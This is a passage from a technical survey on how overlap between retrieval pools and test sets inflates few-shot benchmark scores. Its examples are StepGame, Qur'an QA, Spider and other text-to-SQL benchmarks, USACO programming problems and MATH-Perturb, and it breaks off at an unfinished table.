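A program that looks for identical text would miss most of these repeats, as the word-matching filter did in ELI5, but a sentence encoder might find many of them.

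The test stories also contain sentences that do not affect the answer, which Shi and colleagues call distracting noise. Some extend the chain with new letters, some describe a separate chain, and some give another route to the same answer. The training stories in their experiments had none, so a one-step test story with noise is longer than any one-step training story, even when the relevant sentence is identical. Noise reduces text overlap without changing whether the training answer is correct.

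The zero overlap for longer stories also depends on comparing whole stories. The program chooses the two letters in the question at random, so they may be neighbours, in which case one sentence is enough to answer the question. Two of the three possible pairs are neighbours in a two-sentence story, and 10 of the 55 are in a ten-sentence story, so the level marked "ten steps" includes some easy questions inside long stories. Had the researchers matched only the relevant sentences, as they did for bAbI's task 19, the one-step training items alone should have matched about 41% of the two-sentence items and 11% of the ten-sentence ones, if the formula is right.

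### Accuracy falls with length even without leakage

Li, Hogg and Cohn tested three OpenAI models, all now very old, on a corrected version of StepGame without noise. Every prompt had five fixed demonstrations of the same length as the test item. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 77 | 42 | 21 | 25 | 22 |
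| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62 | 43 | 30 | 29 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| GPT-4, shown how to reason step by step | not tested | 80 | 75 | 85 | 65 |

Leakage is very unlikely to explain why the scores fall in the same order as the expected overlap, because the chance that five random one-step demonstrations include a given test item is only about 0.05%. Short items are easier even when the prompt contains no copies, because the model has fewer links to find and combine.

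The last row supports this explanation. Its demonstrations showed GPT-4 how to find the next link, restate it as a direction and update the coordinates, which raised the score on ten-sentence stories from 25% to 65%. If a shortage of leaked answers had caused the low score, better instructions would not have fixed it. The GPT-4 results come from only 20 items per length, though, so the smaller differences between them mean little.

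Longer items in the original dataset repeat less often, but they are also more likely to have faulty labels, which is another reason for their lower scores. Li, Hogg and Cohn found that 14 of the 214 templates were wrong. One, for instance, placed a letter on the right when the label had it on the left. The faulty templates affected 7.64% of one-sentence stories and 54.29% of ten-sentence ones. The ten-sentence figure is close to the 54.8% expected if each sentence has an independent 7.64% chance of being faulty (1 − (1 − 0.0764)^10).

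A faulty sentence does not always produce a wrong answer, because the answer may not depend on it. Yang, Ishay and Lee found wrong labels on 107 of 1,000 items in the original version with noise. They suspected that one trained model's high scores on short stories came partly from learning these mistakes. Retrieved demonstrations that use the same faulty template as the test item could raise scores in the same way, as with GrailQA's mismatched queries.

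Neither paper compares retrieved with fixed demonstrations, so neither measures how much leakage could add at each length.

### The Qur'an QA dataset

Items in small datasets of real text can repeat for a similar reason. In the Qur'an QA contest, a system receives a question and a passage from the Qur'an and has to pick out the words that answer the question. The 2023 edition paired about 200 questions with passages to make 1,155 items, not counting the hidden test set. With so few questions and a fixed text, the same question or passage is bound to recur.

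Keleg and Magdy (2022) noticed the problem in *SMASH at Qur'an QA 2022* when they fine-tuned a small Arabic language model on the 2022 edition. The model did much better on "what" and yes-or-no questions than on other kinds. The "what" and yes-or-no questions made up 60% of the development split, and most were rewordings of training questions about the same passage, with exactly the same answer.

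They combined the training and development splits and sorted the 819 items into four categories:

| Category | Criterion | Items | New training split | New development split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | The same answer recurs with the same passage or the same question | 300 | 119 | 181 |
| Familiar passage | The passage recurs, but the item is not in the leaked category | 241 | 209 | 32 |
| Rare question | The passage is unique and the question occurs at most three times | 60 | 0 | 60 |
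| Common question | The passage is unique and the question occurs four times or more | 218 | 189 | 29 |

For each set of repeats in the leaked category, they kept one item for training and moved the others to development. They put all items with rare questions in development and split the remaining two categories at random. They then trained a model on the combined training items and scored it separately on each development category.

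The scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Across four versions of the model and ten random starts, they ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 on leaked items and from about 0.25 to 0.4 on rare questions. Keleg and Magdy plotted the other two categories, common questions and familiar passages, without giving exact figures. Scores on both were lower than on leaked items, and scores on common questions were higher than on rare questions or familiar passages.

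Familiar passages are hard because a model that has memorized a passage may repeat the old answer when the question changes. One training question was about how God destroyed the people of Ad. When the test set paired the same passage with a question about the people of Thamud, the model gave the answer about Ad.

Leakage also changed which model scored highest. A version pre-trained on modern Arabic did best on leaked items, while one pre-trained on classical Arabic did best on rare questions. Keleg and Magdy's two submissions of the classical version, with different random starts, scored 0.380 and 0.400 on the hidden test set. These scores were close to its 0.407 and 0.408 on rare questions, so rare questions were a good guide to performance on new items.

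### Questions without an answer

The 2023 edition added items whose passage does not contain an answer. ElKomy and Sarhan (2024), in *TCE at Qur'an QA 2023 Shared Task*, applied the same four categories and placed 56 of these 62 items (90%) in the leaked category, which they call trivial.

This is probably partly a result of the definition. "No answer" is always the same answer, so asking one question about two passages that don't answer it creates a repeated question-answer pair, even if the passages have nothing else in common. In the original development split, the models scored 10% to 35% on the ten items without an answer, so those items were not trivial.

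The finding made the split harder to repair, because removing the leaked category from the development split would also have removed nearly all the items without an answer. ElKomy and Sarhan therefore grouped items linked by shared questions, passages or answers, and moved whole groups without an answer into development. They used the other leaked items and all the common questions for training.

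The new split was not harder overall, as eight of the twelve model set-ups scored higher on it than on the original, some by about 10 points, perhaps because it contained different questions. But only the new split ranked the two finalists in the same order as the hidden test set. AraELECTRA led AraBERT by 53.4% to 50.5% on the original split, while AraBERT led by 54.2% to 53.2% on the new one. On the hidden test set, combined versions of AraBERT scored 57.1% and those of AraELECTRA 53.1%. One correct ranking is only weak evidence for the new split, particularly as each development split had just over 160 items.

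A few-shot method that searched the original training split would also find the leaked items, and for most of them the prompt would contain the answer word for word.

### When long items repeat

The counting argument fails when the steps of an item are not independent choices. Suppose a builder writes 15 templates for ten-step questions, each with one blank that can hold any of 1,000 names. There are only 15,000 possible questions, however many steps each involves. By the same formula, a training split of 10,000 would contain 49% of the test questions and use each template hundreds of times. MetaQA's multi-hop questions are of this kind.

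StepGame's longer stories avoid exact repeats, but not repeats that differ only in their letters. The letters have no meaning, and the answer is a direction, so changing "A is left of B" to "P is left of Q" throughout an item leaves its answer the same. Dividing the number of possible items by the number of ways to assign the letters gives the number of distinct patterns:

| Sentences | Exact items expected in training | Patterns | Patterns expected in training |
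|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 16 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1,536 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 147,456 | 6.6% |

Nearly every two-sentence test item should therefore have a training item with the same structure and answer, which counts as a close match, even though the measured overlap at that length was zero.

The sentences themselves also recur. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* acknowledges that StepGame's language is less varied than ordinary writing because it draws on only 23 to 27 templates per direction. A ten-sentence story may be unique even though each of its phrasings appears many times in the training split. Seeing those phrasings in demonstrations can legitimately help a model read the sentences, but the model still has to work out how they fit together.

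The search method determines whether retrieval would find items with the same structure. An ordinary encoder might rank stories that share letters or phrases with the test item above stories with the same arrangement. A search that first converted each story into directions and ignored the letters would easily find the matching patterns.

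## Text-to-SQL: what happens when the split keeps databases apart

A text-to-SQL system translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. As with knowledge bases, the model writes the query and a program runs it to get the answer. But every database has its own tables and columns, so a query written for one rarely works on another. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), a survey, describes splitting a dataset by question, by query or by database. These splits leave very different amounts of material for retrieval to find.

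### The same query on both sides of the split

The older datasets each cover a single database, such as one of flights or US geography, and their builders usually split them by question. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) points out that different questions can need the same query. The queries for "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" differ only in the course. Splitting by question can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

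They proposed splitting by query. They replaced names and numbers in each query with placeholders, grouped the questions whose queries were then identical, and assigned each group to a single split.

To expose the difference, they built a template-filling baseline. It is a small network that picks a query template from the training split and marks which words of the question belong in the blanks. It cannot write a query with a new structure. They compared it with several networks that can, including one that writes the query piece by piece and copies names from the question. The table gives the percentage of correct queries under the question split and then the query split:

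| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Test questions a training template could answer | Template baseline | Copying network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 100% | 80 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100% | 95 → 0 | 100 → 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 69% | 46 → 0 | 51 → 32 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 84% | 52 → 0 | 59 → 5 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 78% | 57 → 0 | 71 → 20 |
| IMDB | 1.5 | 47% | 0 → 0 | 26 → 9 |
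| Yelp | 1.2 | 25% | 1 → 0 | 12 → 4 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 11% | 0 → 0 | 81 → 74 |

The third column is the score the baseline would get under the question split if it always chose the right template and filled it correctly, so it is a fair estimate of how many test questions have a close match in training. The baseline's design guarantees that it scores zero under the query split. The other network could compose new queries but mostly failed to. On Advising's query split, 675 of its 705 outputs reused the template of some other query in the dataset.

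Scores on Academic hardly change because nearly every question in it has its own query, so the two splits are almost the same. Low repetition doesn't guarantee a good score on new queries, though, as IMDB and Yelp show.

The network tended to copy more when the correct query was short. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues sorted its mistakes on four datasets under both splits. In seven of the eight cases, the correct queries were shorter on average where the network had wrongly reused a template than where it had written something new. That fits the idea that simple items depend more on copying, although the evidence comes from small networks trained in 2018.

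The split also depends on what counts as the same query. On ATIS and GeoQuery, the choice of split made little difference when the comparison used logical forms instead of SQL. For example, a question asking what flights there are between two airports and another asking for a reservation between them have the same SQL but different logical forms. A split by logical form can therefore still separate two questions with the same meaning, which may partly explain the small difference.

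### Spider's databases and difficulty levels

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, went further and split by database, putting all the questions about a database into the same split. Eleven students wrote 10,181 questions about 200 databases, with 5,693 distinct queries. Most published results are for the development split, which has 1,034 questions about 20 databases that do not occur in training.

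Spider grades each query by counting its SQL components: the columns it selects, the conditions it applies, and operations such as grouping, sorting and nesting one query inside another. An easy query counts the cars with more than four cylinders:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4`

A hard one finds the European countries that have at least three car manufacturers. With the table names written out, it is:

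```
SELECT countries.country_name
FROM countries
JOIN continents ON countries.continent = continents.cont_id
JOIN car_makers ON car_makers.country = countries.country_id
WHERE continents.continent = 'Europe'
GROUP BY countries.country_name
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3
```

This query joins three tables, keeps the European rows, groups them by country, and drops any country with fewer than three makers. The development split has 248 easy, 446 medium, 174 hard and 166 extra hard questions. These levels measure only complexity, not novelty as GrailQA's do.

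Exact match and execution accuracy are two common ways to score a query. Exact match compares the query with the reference clause by clause, ignoring order within a clause. Execution accuracy runs both queries and checks whether they return the same result. It accepts a correct query written differently from the reference, but also a wrong query that happens to return the right result, for instance when both results are empty. Scores below are execution accuracy unless stated otherwise.

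Yu and colleagues tested trained networks on Spider split both at random and by database. TypeSQL had the best exact-match score on the random split, 33.0%, but fell to 8.2% on the database split, below SQLNet, which fell from 18.3% to 12.4%. TypeSQL also fell on complex queries, from 38.4% to 7.6% on medium ones, from 24.1% to 3.8% on hard ones and from 14.4% to 0.8% on extra hard ones. At every level of complexity, the random split can put questions about the same database, and sometimes rewordings of the same question, in both the training and test sets. Familiar column names probably helped too, so repeated queries may not explain the whole fall.

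Keeping databases apart doesn't remove every close match. "How many books are there?" and "How many high schoolers are there?" concern different Spider databases, but their SQL queries differ only in the table name. Such matches should be most common among easy queries, which have few possible structures. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) describes a stricter split that replaces table and column names, as well as values, with placeholders so that no query structure occurs on both sides.

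### Retrieved and random demonstrations on Spider

DAIL-SQL is a prompting method designed to find queries with a similar structure in other databases. As *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023) explains, it hides subject-specific words before comparing questions, and it also considers how similar the queries are. ACT-SQL, another prompting method, retrieves by the similarity of the questions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DCG-SQL*, ran both with retrieved and with random demonstrations, four in each prompt. They then tested their own retriever in the same way, with five:

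| Retrieval method | Model | Random | Retrieved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-SQL | GPT-4 | 83.2 | 83.9 | +0.7 |
| ACT-SQL | Llama 3.1-8B | 75.6 | 75.0 | −0.6 |
| DAIL-SQL | GPT-4 | 80.8 | 82.1 | +1.3 |
| DAIL-SQL | Llama 3.1-8B | 69.3 | 69.9 | +0.6 |
| DCG-SQL | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8 | 83.3 | +4.5 |
| DCG-SQL | Llama 3.1-8B | 73.0 | 82.1 | +9.1 |

The first four differences could be due to chance, since 1.3 points on 1,034 questions is about 13 answers and 0.7 is about 7. They are also far smaller than the 20-point gains on GrailQA's familiar questions and on WebQSP, where the pool held queries that needed only a name changed. If Spider has few close matches, its retrieval gain is mostly an estimate of g_other, the help that retrieval gives on items without a close match.

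The last two rows show that this help can be substantial when the search is better. DCG-SQL's retriever represents each question together with the tables and columns it needs, and is trained to select demonstrations that make the correct query more probable. Its demonstrations had queries much closer in structure to the target than those from DAIL-SQL or ACT-SQL. A small model gained nine points on databases absent from the pool, which looks mostly like legitimate learning from examples.

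With the same retriever, GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact-match score rose by nearly 24 points, from 47.0% to 70.7%, while its execution accuracy rose by only 4.5 points. SQL often allows several correct queries for one question, and Spider's annotators followed a protocol for choosing among them. Demonstrations with a similar structure show the model which form the annotators preferred. Most of the exact-match gain therefore seems to come from learning the dataset's style, which makes no difference to someone who only needs the right answer.

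### Do easy queries gain most?

*PTD-SQL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared random and retrieved demonstrations at each difficulty level. Its method sorts questions into four types, such as filtering or combining sets, then picks four demonstrations of the same type as the test question. It chooses two because they are similar in meaning to the test question and two because they share words with it.

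| Model | Demonstrations | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Random | 90.3 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 77.1 |
| ChatGPT | Retrieved | 90.7 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4 | Random | 94.4 | 88.8 | 83.3 | 62.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4 | Retrieved | 94.8 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 64.5 | 85.7 |

Retrieval gave ChatGPT about 33 more correct answers, only one of them to an easy question. ChatGPT's largest gain was 7.2 points, on hard questions. GPT-4 gained less than 2 points at every level.

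This comparison understates the effect of retrieval because the random demonstrations were already of the right type. The pattern across difficulty levels also depends on the search method. When Luo and colleagues retrieved by meaning alone, ChatGPT gained 2.0 points on easy queries, 1.5 on medium, 2.5 on hard and 2.4 on extra hard. The gain on easy queries equals about a fifth of the errors ChatGPT made on them with random demonstrations, a larger fraction than at any other level. But it amounts to only five questions, so it is weak evidence that easy queries benefit from close matches. If they do, the benefit is hard to detect because scores are already above 90%.

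Lee, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SQL*, make the opposite claim. They say that methods like DAIL-SQL take answers directly from the training set, which inflates scores on simpler queries. Their own method needs no pool. For each test question, the model writes ten similar questions about the same database, with queries and reasoning, rates them, and keeps those that score at least 8 out of 10. They report these results:

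| Demonstrations | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 65.8 | 40.3 | 69.1 |
| Retrieved (DAIL-SQL) | GPT-4 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 83.1 |
| Self-generated (SAFE-SQL) | GPT-4 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Self-generated (SAFE-SQL) | GPT-4o | 93.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 87.9 |

These figures don't support the claim. DAIL-SQL's lead over the prompt without demonstrations is smallest on easy queries (6.4 points) and largest on extra hard ones (21.7). SAFE-SQL also beats DAIL-SQL on easy queries. The training split contains none of the test databases, so retrieval could supply a finished answer only in the rare case where table and column names happened to match.

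The self-generated demonstrations can closely resemble the test question without revealing the reference answer. For a question about listing singers' names, countries and ages in order of age, the model generated an example about listing the same details for singers from a particular country. If the model is wrong about the database, its examples will presumably contain the same mistake. Even so, SAFE-SQL scored 12.7 points higher than DAIL-SQL on extra hard queries. Part of that lead probably comes from other features, since removing the written reasoning alone lowered GPT-4o's overall score by 3.5 points. Spider has been public since 2018, so a model may also reproduce memorised queries when it writes examples, which would be training contamination.

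Comparisons between papers are even less certain. DIN-SQL, a method with fixed demonstrations, scores 74.2% with GPT-4 in the SAFE-SQL paper, 80.4% in the PTD-SQL paper and 82.8% in the DCG-SQL paper. That spread is several times the usual retrieval gain for GPT-4, so only comparisons within the same set-up are much use here. Annotation errors in these benchmarks make small differences even less reliable.

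### Demonstrations from the same database

Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *Selective Demonstrations for Cross-domain Text-to-SQL*, tested what happens when the demonstrations concern the same database as the test question. They used Codex on Spider and on KaggleDBQA, which has 272 questions about eight databases. For each test question, they drew demonstrations at random from the other questions about its database, but left out any whose query had the same template. For comparison, they took demonstrations from Spider's training databases, either at random or by retrieval:

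| Demonstrations | Spider | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 26.8 |
| Other databases, random | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| Other databases, retrieved by question | 81.2 | 42.6 |
| Other databases, retrieved by draft query | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Same database, 30 random | 84.6 | 71.7 |

In retrieval by draft query, Codex attempts the test question without demonstrations, and the search then looks for similar attempts in the pool. On KaggleDBQA, this method scored 15 points higher than random demonstrations. The pool comes from a different dataset, so little of this gain is likely to be leakage. A large retrieval gain can be legitimate, particularly when the model starts from a low score.

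Random demonstrations from the same database did better still. They beat random demonstrations from other databases by about 6 points on Spider and 34 on KaggleDBQA. The two sets may have differed in size, but that is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap, because adding more demonstrations from other databases soon stopped helping.

To find out what the model was learning, Chang and Fosler-Lussier replaced either the queries or the questions in the demonstrations with ones written by Codex. With real questions and Codex's own guesses as the queries, the benefit was small on Spider and absent on KaggleDBQA. Most of the benefit remained when they kept the real queries and had Codex write the questions. The queries show which tables people combine, which columns they care about and how they express common requests.

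*How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL* (Chang and Fosler-Lussier, 2023) found that telling Codex how the tables were linked raised its score by 1.3 points when the prompt had no demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations from the same database, that information made no difference, though sample values from the tables still added 1.3 points. The demonstrated queries presumably already contained the links, but they mention too few values to show what the columns contain.

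### Leakage or realistic deployment?

By the definition used for other tasks, most of this advantage is not prompt leakage. Chang and Fosler-Lussier removed demonstrations whose query would be correct for the test question after changing a name or number. Some near matches probably remained. For example, a query for high schoolers' names and grades has a different template from a query for names alone, but deleting one column turns the first into the second. KaggleDBQA also averages only 34 questions per database, so 30 demonstrations would include nearly every other question about the same database.

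Many real systems do have examples from the same database, because a company usually runs text-to-SQL on its own database and can save the queries that worked. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a system for financial data that has to find companies in a table of 20 million. To compare it with DAIL-SQL, its developers gave DAIL-SQL a bank of stored queries to search. The bank presumably covers the same database, so same-database retrieval would be the normal condition for that system.

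As with GrailQA's familiar questions, the score is a sensible estimate for similar use, which here means querying a database that already has a stock of solved queries. Spider's usual split is meant to measure performance on a database that nobody has queried before. Comparing scores across the two settings would be misleading, because on KaggleDBQA a method that can see the test database's other queries could score 30 points higher than a better method that can't.

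The same reasoning applies to repeated templates. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept the question split when a dataset covers everything its users might want to know, because the remaining difficulty is recognising a familiar request in new words. In *EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, every question template occurs in training, validation and test by design, and only the wordings differ. Each template has at least 30 training examples, so a few-shot method could fill its prompt with examples from the same template as any answerable test question.

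Researchers can also lose this separation by accident when a benchmark lacks a convenient pool of demonstrations. For BIRD, a harder benchmark with larger databases, Luo and colleagues randomly set aside a fifth of the development questions to train their classifier and supply demonstrations. This almost certainly left questions about the same databases on both sides of the split. PTD-SQL with GPT-4 then scored 57.0%, compared with 53.6% for DAIL-SQL, a lead of 3.4 points. Its lead was only slightly smaller, at 2.6 points, on Spider, where its demonstrations came from other databases. Same-database demonstrations may therefore have contributed little to PTD-SQL's lead, but they could have raised both scores if DAIL-SQL searched the same pool.

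## Programming contests and mathematics: borrowed solutions

A retrieved SQL query may need only a few names changed to answer a new question, but a solution to a programming or mathematics problem usually needs more adapting because the new problem requires something different. Retrieved solutions can also raise scores on these problems, though it is harder to tell whether the model copied an old solution or learned a technique from it.

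### Solved problems from the same contest

*Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 307 past problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). For each problem, the model must write a program that passes 10 to 17 hidden tests within time and memory limits. The contest has four tiers, from bronze, which requires ideas such as simulation and sorting, to platinum, which requires specialised data structures.

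The benchmark has no training split, so for each problem Shi and colleagues used the other 306 as the retrieval pool. Each pool item contains the problem, an explanation of its solution and a working Python program. GPT-4 first drafted a solution, and BM25 then searched the pool using both the problem and the draft, because the draft includes algorithms that the problem's story leaves out. The two most similar problems went into the prompt with their solutions.

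The researchers also tried two other kinds of help. One was a chapter from an algorithms textbook, which they retrieved in the same way. The other was feedback, where GPT-4 saw how its program did on the sample tests in the problem statement and could revise it three times. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Tier | Problems | No help | Textbook | Solved problems | Feedback | Feedback and solved problems |
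|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 123 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 26.2 | 24.4 | 35.8 |
| Silver | 100 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Gold | 63 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Platinum | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 307 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 12.4 | 20.2 |

Solved problems alone raised the overall score by 5.6 points, or about 17 problems. Roughly nine of those were bronze, six silver and two gold, so most of the gain was in the lower tiers. The silver score rose more than the bronze score in relative terms, tripling while the bronze score rose by about a third.

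The baseline prompt has no demonstrations. Shi and colleagues did not test randomly chosen solved problems, so some of the gain may come from seeing any worked solution. The pool also favours the lower tiers, because it contains 122 other bronze problems for a given bronze problem but only 20 other platinum problems for a platinum one.

The textbook results help separate technique from borrowed code, because a chapter explains an algorithm without solving a similar contest problem. The textbook produced about half as much gain as solved problems did on gold, slightly less than half on silver, and almost none on bronze. Bronze problems require no formal knowledge of algorithms, so a textbook helps little with them. GPT-4 must have gained something else from the solved bronze problems, such as code for reading an awkward input or a way of reasoning about a similar story. The numbers are small,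 though, and the textbook's gain on gold is only about one problem.

GPT-3.5 gained nearly as much as GPT-4, rising from 0.6% to 5.5% with one retrieved problem. In a separate test, people gave both models hints, without revealing the fix, on 15 problems that neither had solved. GPT-4 then solved 13 and GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-3.5 could not use the hints but still benefited from finished solutions, which suggests that it was reusing code. But this is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5 had already failed those 15 problems with every method.

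### Reused settings and memorised solutions

USACO sometimes reuses a problem's setting. For example, a gold and a platinum problem are both called "pareidolia" and concern the same kind of string, but Shi and colleagues say the two need very different algorithms. They found that the prompt contained at least one problem with the same setting for 33% of the problems GPT-4 newly solved with retrieval.

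If GPT-4 had failed all of those without the relative, the 5.6-point gain would shrink by about 2 points. It could shrink by more if retrieval also made GPT-4 fail some problems it had solved before, because the number of newly solved problems would then exceed 17. Shi and colleagues did not rerun the test without the relatives. They also do not report the share of unsolved problems that had a relative in the prompt, which would show whether a relative made success more likely.

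They tested for memorisation because similar problems might prompt GPT-4 to recall a solution it had seen in training, as Golchin and colleagues suspected in classification. When they removed the code and explanations from the retrieved problems, leaving only the problem statements, GPT-4 kept just 3.18% of the performance. This is probably a share of the gain, since 3.18% of the full score would be far below the score with no help. They also found no significant overlap between the generated programs and the official solutions.

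This is reasonable evidence that the retrieved problem statements did not trigger recall, but it isn't evidence against copying from the prompt. Removing the solutions also removes everything GPT-4 could copy, so a model that only copied would show the same drop in score.

Training contamination may still have raised the scores. Shi and colleagues tested the models on 36 problems released after the models' training data ended, and every model scored zero. If GPT-4 had an 8.7% chance of solving each problem, it would score zero about 4% of the time. The researchers note that USACO gets harder every year and that 36 problems is a small sample, so contamination is only one possible reason for the zeros.

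*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) deals with contamination by collecting contest problems before any solutions appear online. Prompt leakage is still possible because a new contest problem can reuse an old setting, and the old solution may be in the retrieval pool.

### Scores since GPT-4

Newer models score much higher than GPT-4 on these problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking of AI agents whose tests include the same 307 problems. Most of its runs used a version of the method above that retrieves both solved problems and textbook chapters. GPT-4 scored 12.5% with that combination in 2024. The leaderboard's *USACO* page lists 45.0% for GPT-4.1, 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 69.7% for GPT-5, all released in 2025.

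GPT-4.1 has a second score, 25.4%, from a run that used a general-purpose agent instead of the retrieval method. The 20-point difference can't be attributed to retrieval alone, because the two agents also differ in other ways.

The set-up itself is also in some doubt. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for test material that had entered prompts, examples or scoring programs. They list a confirmed leak of this kind in an earlier version of the USACO retrieval method, but did not establish that it raised any score.

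Models can now solve some platinum problems. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model, as solving 3 of 15 platinum problems in a newer USACO set. Developers are now pursuing harder goals. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) concerns contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, where about the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

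Current models probably solve most bronze problems without help, so borrowed solutions would now help most in the upper tiers, the reverse of the pattern with GPT-4.

### MATH-Perturb: the original solution beside an altered problem

A more direct test is to change a problem and put the original in the prompt. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard alteration of each. The original method still works on the simple alteration, which is often just a change of numbers, but not on the hard one. Both alterations stay close to the original wording but change the answer.

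An ordinary search would find the original for nearly every altered problem. Huang and colleagues ranked all 279 originals by their similarity to each altered problem. The average of 1/rank for the correct original was 0.995 for simple alterations and 0.986 for hard ones, where 1 would mean that it always ranked first.

They then gave each model one demonstration, either the original problem with its solution or a random problem from the same branch of mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 8 of the 15 models that they tested in both ways:

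| Model | Simple: none | Simple: random | Simple: original | Hard: none | Hard: random | Hard: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.4 | 76.0 | 88.2 | 56.6 | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 63.1 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 62.4 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | 45.5 | 68.1 | 26.5 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
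| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 27.2 | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| MetaMath-13B | 7.5 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

On average, the 15 models scored 14.2 points higher on simple alterations when shown the original problem and its solution than when shown a random demonstration, and 4.7 points higher on hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 64.5% on the original problems without a demonstration, so the solution in the prompt must have helped a lot when it scored 83.2% on simple alterations. It still got 17% of these wrong, even though the method in that solution worked for them.

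o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained almost nothing on simple alterations because it already solved 95% of them. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so most would probably show the same ceiling.

### How the original misleads

On hard alterations, small overall changes conceal larger movements in both directions. Huang and colleagues counted the problems that a model got right only with the original in the prompt, and those it got right only without it:

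| Model | Right only with the original | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38 | 27 |
| o1-preview | 26 | 21 |
| o1-mini | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31 | 32 |
| MetaMath-13B | 5 | 11 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the middle column to useful knowledge in the original solution and the last column to the model being misled. Both counts probably overestimate these effects, because a model can get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next with the same prompt. On one hard alteration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Equal counts such as o1-mini's 24 and 24 could be mostly due to chance. Running the same prompt twice and counting the changes would show how many to expect by chance, but they do not report doing that.

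The difference between the columns is more reliable, and it mostly favours including the original in the prompt. Of 18 models tested with and without the original, 12 did better with it on hard alterations, 3 did worse and 3 did not change. So an unsuitable solution in the prompt usually helped slightly more than it harmed.

The paper also analyses 20 errors on hard alterations, although these come from attempts without a demonstration. It estimates that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Weaker models made more ordinary mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic or missed cases.

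In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard alteration puts the three in a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both of the others, which lowers the probability to 1/36. In some attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. In another problem, the original task was to find all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the altered task was to find only the smallest. o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer instead of only 10.

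Models seldom reproduced an old solution word for word, but 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on hard altered problems were the correct answers to the original problems, as were 14 of GPT-4o's 169. These prompts did not include the original solution. Including it could plausibly cause more such mistakes, but Huang and colleagues did not categorize the errors that models made when given demonstrations.

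### Correct demonstrations with irrelevant numbers

A demonstration can mislead even when its method is suitable. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant numbers to the solved word problems used as demonstrations, but not to the test questions, and left the solutions unchanged. For instance, a problem about adding 7 marbles to 4 also gave the marbles' weight. The study separates simple from complex problems, though it does not concern leakage.

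The researchers used 16 demonstrations and three sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Model | Simple: clean | Simple: all altered | Complex: clean | Complex: all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
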